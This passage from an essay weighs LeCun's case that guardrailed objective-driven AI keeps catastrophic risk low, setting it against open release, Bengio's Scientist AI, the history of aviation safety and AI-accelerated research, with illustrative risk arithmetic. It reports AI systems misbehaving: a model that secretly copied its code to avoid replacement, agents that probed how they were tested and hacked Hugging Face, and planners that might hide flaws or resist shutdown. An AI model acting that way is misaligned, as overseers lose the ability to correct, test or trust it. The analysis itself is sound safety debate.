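LeCun also wants AI to be open, so that people can download a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run or change it themselves. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the concentration of power through proprietary AI is "a much bigger danger than everything else". In Davos he said that AI systems will soon mediate people's "entire digital diet", and that it would be catastrophic for democracy and cultural diversity if a few companies on the American West Coast or in China controlled those systems. His Tapestry project is meant to produce an open model that people around the world can adapt, while contributors keep control of their own data. He also expects open AI to win commercially, just as the free operating system Linux displaced the proprietary systems that ran internet servers in the 1990s.

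His worry about concentration also applies to objective-driven AI. If a few companies owned very capable machines that always obeyed them, everyone else could be in trouble even if every guardrail worked.

Open release is hard to combine with guardrails that everyone must keep. Even if the machine can't change its guardrails, someone who has downloaded the whole system can. If engineers can correct a safety distance by changing a single number, a malicious user could set that number to zero. Developers put a language model's refusals into its weights, so removing them usually takes some further training. That is a weak defence, but a guardrail written as a line of code is even easier to remove.

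The separation between the parts adds to the problem. The world model is expensive to train and contains no guardrails, while the cost function is comparatively easy to write. If a company published an excellent world model along with a planner that had careful guardrails, other people could attach their own planner to the world model and give that planner any objective they liked.

Developers could prevent this by keeping the world model on their own servers, or by making it run only on hardware that checks whether the guardrails are in place. Either would give someone central control over who may use the system, which is what LeCun wants to avoid. In July 2025, according to Digital Watch, Thompson pressed him on possible contradictions in his case for open source. The tension between openness and secure guardrails would grow as systems became more powerful. An open model for controlling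 a turbine poses a small risk, but one that could plan an attack on a country's infrastructure would pose a much larger one.

### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun's answer to misuse is his "AI police", well-built AI that will outmatch bad AI. On this view, not every builder needs to keep the guardrails, as long as the strongest systems have them.

Governments and large companies have more computing power, data and staff than criminals do, so they will usually get the best systems first. They can use these systems to repair software before anyone attacks it. Similarly, email filters already stop most spam, even though anyone can send it.

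Better technology doesn't always win, however. Defenders have to find and fix every flaw, because an attacker may need only one. If there were 100 attempts at a catastrophic attack each year and defenders stopped 999 of every 1,000, one would succeed about every ten years. Some attacks are also much faster than the response to them. A good AI might design a vaccine against an engineered virus within a day, but people would still have to manufacture it and deliver it to billions.

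AI systems that police other AI systems would also need unusual powers. To stop a hostile system, they might have to enter other people's computers, cut off their networks or seize their money. A cautious guardrail would forbid all of this, so the builders would have to relax the rules for the systems with the most power to do harm.

The argument is weakest if very capable AI arrives soon. It depends on the best systems being controllable by design, and LeCun himself says the best systems of late 2026 are not. If progress continued in the same way, the AI police would be language-model agents too, which he regards as a recipe for disaster.

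### Why Bengio is still worried

Yoshua Bengio is also designing AI that is meant to be safe, but he draws the opposite conclusion about the risk. In *Introducing LawZero*, he announced a non-profit that would develop what he calls Scientist AI. This system would have no goals of its own, take no actions and keep no memory from one question to the next. Given some statements about the world, it would estimate the probability that another statement is true. Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

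Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for an agent that people don't trust. It would estimate how likely each proposed action was to cause harm and block the action if the probability was too high. LeCun also proposes checking predicted consequences in advance. The main difference is that his system predicts in order to reach a goal, whereas Bengio wants a predictor without goals, so that no goal distorts its answers.

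Bengio's design has difficulties too, because somebody must decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. The limit on risk has to be very strict for an agent that takes many actions. A million actions, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm, would be expected to cause serious harm about ten times. Bengio presents Scientist AI as a research programme and wrote that nobody yet knows how to make sure advanced AI won't harm people.

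Bengio's concern comes only partly from doubts about his own design. He wrote that he was "deeply concerned" by signs of deception and self-preservation in existing agents. In one experiment, a model that learned it was about to be replaced secretly copied its code to the place where the new version would run. He also wrote that competition encourages companies and countries to speed up without enough caution. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) argued for regulation alongside the technical work. He was still alarmed a year later, when *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could threaten human survival within ten years.

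Someone could fully trust a design and still worry that the first very capable systems won't use it. If the design carried no risk and all other systems carried a conditional risk of 30%, the chance that the first very capable systems use the design would have to be about 97% to bring the overall conditional risk down to 1%. If the other systems carried a risk of 10%, that chance would still have to be 90%. Most of the industry is working on language models, so neither figure looks realistic for AI that arrives within a few years.

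LeCun and Bengio agree that today's agents are unsafe and that a better design is possible. LeCun is unworried largely because he doesn't expect unsafe agents of this kind to become very capable. Bengio thinks companies may make them dangerously powerful before anyone has a safe alternative ready.

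## How much does the claim depend on time to test and refine?

LeCun expects that turning a promising design into a reliable machine will take time. He has written that making AI safe will be "a process of iterative refinement", as it was with cars and aeroplanes, and that arguing about safety before someone has a half-credible design is "discussing the sex of angels". TechSpot reported that he told the BBC that asking how to make AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one.

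If an AI becomes safe only through years of correction, the case for low concern depends on when it arrives. Early arrival would leave people relying on an unfinished version.

LeCun once wrote that nobody can just solve the alignment problem, "let alone do it in 4 years", because engineering for reliability never works that way. He was criticizing people who hoped for a quick solution, but the point applies to his own design too. If the first objective-driven systems appeared in 2028 and reached human level in 2031, their engineers would have had three years to make them reliable, less than the four he suggested were too few.

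The argument that the debate is premature also weakens confidence that the design would be safe. LeCun told TIME that engineers had not begun to solve the safety problem because "we don't even have a good design for a superintelligent AI system yet". In the same answer, he said he thought such systems could be safe if builders hardwired their objectives. He may be right that critics can't show that an unbuilt machine would be dangerous, but for the same reason he can't show that it would be safe. Putting off the debate is reasonable only if there will be plenty of time between the first credible design and the first dangerous system.

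### What refinement needs

Engineers who improve a machine by trial and error need several things:

- prototypes that work well enough to fail in instructive ways
- failures small enough for people to survive them and change the design
- openness about what went wrong, so that one company's accident teaches the others
- enough years between one generation and the next to find the flaws and fix them

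LeCun illustrated the need for prototypes on the Lex Fridman Podcast while arguing that chatbots would not much help people who want to build weapons. According to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for a rocket engine would have to blow up a dozen engines before one worked. Objective-driven AI has prototypes of a kind, robot arms that plan with JEPA models. But most of those planners have no guardrails, so engineers have barely started to refine the part that is supposed to provide safety.

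Software has a real advantage over rocket engines here, because engineers can run a program a million times without blowing anything up. How much this helps depends on how long each test takes. Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of failing in any one trial, and it gets through n independent trials without a failure. Engineers can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which so long a run of successes would have only a 5% chance:

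(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. With enough computers, a simulated robot could carry a simulated knife past someone that many times in a few days. But if the system runs a company, and each trial has to last a month for harmful effects to appear, 3 million trials would take 250,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, they would take 25 years.

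A fast simulation of a company would shorten the tests, but someone would have to accurately model how employees, customers and governments respond to the system. The same problem makes guardrails against loss of control so hard to write. The system must also behave the same way in a test as in real use, and engineers can't assume it will, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents worked hard to find out how a test scored them.

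### Where the comparison with aviation holds

LeCun said on the podcast that engineers never found a general principle for safe turbojets, and that it took decades of fine-tuning to make them reliable. The table shows how safe flying has become, using estimates by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT of a passenger's risk of dying each time they board a commercial flight anywhere in the world. The estimates come from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

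| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Times safer than the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 |

Flying became about 39 times safer over roughly half a century, and it kept improving long after people might have expected the easy gains to run out. This supports LeCun's view that an imperfect first version can lead to an extremely safe machine, and his complaint about critics who assume engineers will switch on a superintelligence without testing it. He told TIME this is like imagining that the builders of the first transatlantic jet would have put a thousand people in it without a test flight.

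But the same figures show that refinement can be slow. Suppose the conditional risk from very capable AI started at 20% and halved every ten years, about the rate at which flying has become safer. The risk would still be about 14% after five years, and it would take 43 years to fall below 1%. AI engineers may well learn faster than aircraft engineers did, but if the systems arrive soon, LeCun's claim depends on them learning much faster.

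According to Digital Watch, he told Nicholas Thompson in July 2025 that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as the next jetliner you board is to blow up. He explained that the risk on a jetliner is tiny because people have worked on its reliability for decades. The comparison skips those decades, because the first objective-driven systems will have no such history. They would be more like early jets than the jets of 2025, and even the table's first period begins more than a decade after airlines introduced jets.

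### Where it fails

The biggest difference between aviation and AI is how much harm one failure could do. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. But each crash killed at most a few hundred people on board, and everyone else could ground the aircraft and look for the cause. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or one in about 4.8 million, with 394 deaths on board. If AI systems made 38.7 million important decisions a year and failed at the same rate, they would also fail about eight times a year, and whether that was tolerable would depend on how bad the worst failure was.

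Unlike an aircraft, a capable planner might hide its flaws from its engineers and resist being taken out of service if its cost function gave it a reason to. It might also search for weaknesses in its guardrails. LeCun told Fridman that "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet" and that the same is true of AI. This is partly true, since a more accurate world model makes the guardrails more reliable. But experiments with JEPA planners showed that a longer search can produce a worse plan.

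LeCun also argued that AI needs no special provisions for safety, because turbojet makers have no separate safety group. This leaves out much of what made aviation safe. Barnett credits better technology, but also training and the work of two US agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board. In 2018–2022, passengers in the countries with the worst records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the countries with the best, even though airlines around the world buy from the same few manufacturers. IATA also found that airlines on its register of audited carriers had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines.

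Thompson put this objection to LeCun, pointing out that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries, while AI has almost no regulation. LeCun saw little difference. He said that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also has to pass careful tests and get government approval, and that chatbots don't have to only because the risk of major harm from them is small. That is a good answer for narrow products with a clear purpose, but it doesn't cover a general agent that a developer is testing or using inside its own laboratory, as OpenAI was when its agents hacked Hugging Face.

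Even aviation has trouble with openness. The Chicago Convention, an international treaty, requires states to investigate accidents and publish what they find. But IATA's analysis of investigations from 2019 to 2023 found that only 63% of accident reports met the requirements, and only 19% of those in Africa. According to the Chinese financial news site JRJ, LeCun expected in Seoul in October 2026 that openness would be one of the defenders' advantages in cybersecurity, because they can share information more freely than attackers. Defenders often share what they know, but companies competing to build the most capable AI have strong reasons to keep quiet about how their systems work and fail.

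### From rats to people

LeCun's main reply, which he gave to Thompson, is that animal-level systems will come before human-level ones and leave time to work on safety. A rat-level machine with a bad guardrail might ruin a laboratory, but it would not take over a government. If engineers fix each generation before they build the next, they don't have to get the guardrails right on the first attempt at human-level AI.

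This argument is strong for accidents that look similar at every level of capability. If a robot rat runs into people because its world model misjudges distances, engineers can correct the fault before they build a more capable robot that shares it. The incidents of 2026 also fit his account in one respect, because AI agents caused real trouble before they were capable of catastrophe, and developers had a chance to repair their sandboxes. JRJ reports that LeCun drew a similar lesson from AI-related attacks on Korean financial companies, which he blamed on weak security that better engineering can fix.

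Other faults may not appear until a system is quite capable. A rat-level machine can't understand that its engineers plan to change its guardrails next week, so it can't resist the change, and they can learn little from its good behaviour about whether a human-level version would resist. Submission to humans, a guardrail LeCun considers essential, would therefore be among the least tested in the early stages.

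The stages may be less orderly than the animal comparison implies. As LeCun often points out, today's AI is far better at exams than at household chores. A future system could have the physical skills of a cat but the programming ability of an expert. Engineers who judged it by its movements might think they had several stages left when it could already do serious harm through a computer.

LeCun also told Fridman that no one will get far ahead because knowledge spreads fast in this industry. He said that within three months, others had reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. This fast spread makes it less likely that a single rogue system will outclass all others. But if a new capability reaches many developers in three months, engineers have very little time to find its flaws before it is widely used.

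### Could AI shorten the steps?

AI now does part of AI research, so the time between stages may be shrinking. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that the company seems to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

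The exact ratio depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on an index that combines many benchmarks. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's own contribution accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

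If overall progress has doubled, the researchers themselves must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. Since compute has not sped up, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

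progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

so doubling or tripling progress with the same compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra adds that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and she settles on a speed-up of around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she calls her figure very uncertain. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

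That extrapolation may well fail. METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

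LeCun could reply that Anthropic builds language models, which he thinks will never reach human level, and that AI can't speed up everything a world model needs. For example, a robot still takes an hour to collect an hour of experience. This is a good reason to doubt that his own architecture will advance at Anthropic's pace. It is less reassuring about the arrival of very capable AI in general, because systems without guardrails would then be advancing faster than the design that has them.

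Refinement depends on whether safety work speeds up as much as development does. Suppose developers build a new generation every 12 months, and engineers need nine months to find and fix the flaws in each, so they can keep up. If development doubles in speed, a new generation arrives every six months, and after four generations the engineers have had 24 months to do 36 months of work. They are then a year behind and haven't examined the newest systems. If AI also halves the time needed for safety work, to four and a half months per generation, they can keep up again.

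AI will surely help with some of that work, such as finding bugs in the code that enforces a guardrail. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade automatically. Deciding whether a plan leaves people in control is not that kind of task, so safety work could easily speed up less than development.

A plan to fix each stage before the next also relies on people noticing how fast the stages are coming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning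 threshold for such risks.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a sensible reason, and it had let METR see far more than outsiders usually can. Still, the system that made flying safe depends on airlines sharing evidence about crashes, even when it might help a rival.

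### Putting the premises together

A simple formula shows how the premises combine. The numbers in it are illustrative and do not come from data. Let b be the conditional risk without sound guardrails, a the chance that the first very capable systems use LeCun's design, s the chance that the guardrails are adequate and hold, and k the chance that every relevant builder keeps them. If the guardrails remove the whole risk when all three conditions are met, and none of it otherwise, the conditional risk is

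r = b × (1 − a × s × k)

| Case | a | s | k | Risk if b = 20% | Risk if b = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The design has time to mature | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.4% | 0.27% |
| Early arrival | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 18.1% | 0.90% |
| Early arrival, with the design certain to be used | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 10.4% | 0.52% |

With b at 20%, guardrails cut the risk by almost three quarters if the design has had time to mature, but by only about a tenth if very capable AI arrives early. All three probabilities are lower in the early case because researchers need time to make the architecture competitive, engineers need time to correct the guardrails, and governments need time to make builders keep them.

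Better guardrails alone would hardly help in the early case. If s rose from 0.6 to 1, the risk would fall only from 18.1% to 16.8%, because the first very capable systems probably wouldn't have the guardrails. Ensuring that the design is used would reduce the risk more, but only to about 10%. For the risk to fall below 1%, the product of the three probabilities would have to exceed 0.95, so each would have to be above 98% if they were equal.

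If b is 1%, the risk is below 1% in every case, but it would be only 1% without guardrails. Someone who starts from so low a figure already thinks very capable AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, perhaps because machines have no desire to dominate or because good AI will defeat bad AI. LeCun holds both views. They may be correct, but then those views justify his low concern, and the guardrails only make a small risk smaller. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the worried group's forecasts implied a b close to 20%, while the sceptics' forecasts implied one well below 1%. The choice of b therefore matters more than anything else in the table.

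### What the formula leaves out

The three probabilities depend on one another. Multiplying them is still correct if s is the chance that the guardrails are adequate *given* that developers use the design, and k is the chance that builders keep them given both. People make mistakes when they estimate each number separately. If the mature and early cases are equally likely and b is 20%, the average of their risks is 11.8%. Averaging a, s and k first and then multiplying them would give 13%, which is slightly too pessimistic because favourable conditions tend to occur together. But even the correct average understates the risk in the early case.

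Stricter guardrails are more likely to be adequate, but they also give builders more reason to remove them, so some of the dependence between these two probabilities works against the design. Suppose stricter guardrails raised the chance that they are adequate (s) from 0.6 to 0.9 but lowered the chance that builders keep them (k) from 0.8 to 0.5. If the design were certain to be used, the risk would rise slightly, from 10.4% to 11%.

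The formula understates LeCun's case by treating guardrails as either fully effective or useless. An imperfect guardrail may still stop most harmful plans, and one careless builder need not cause a catastrophe if everyone else's systems are sound. If b were halved on average when guardrails are flawed or missing, the 10.4% would fall to 5.2%. A guardrail that fails in a small way can also be replaced by a better one, which fits LeCun's hope that people will catch mistakes in time.

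The formula understates the risk by assuming it is zero when everything works. A dictator could still use perfectly obedient machines to take permanent control. Confidence in the guardrails could also raise b, because people might let an objective-driven system control power grids or weapons that they would never let a chatbot control. If that raised b from 20% to 30%, the risk from early arrival would rise from 10.4% to 15.6%, even if every developer used the design.
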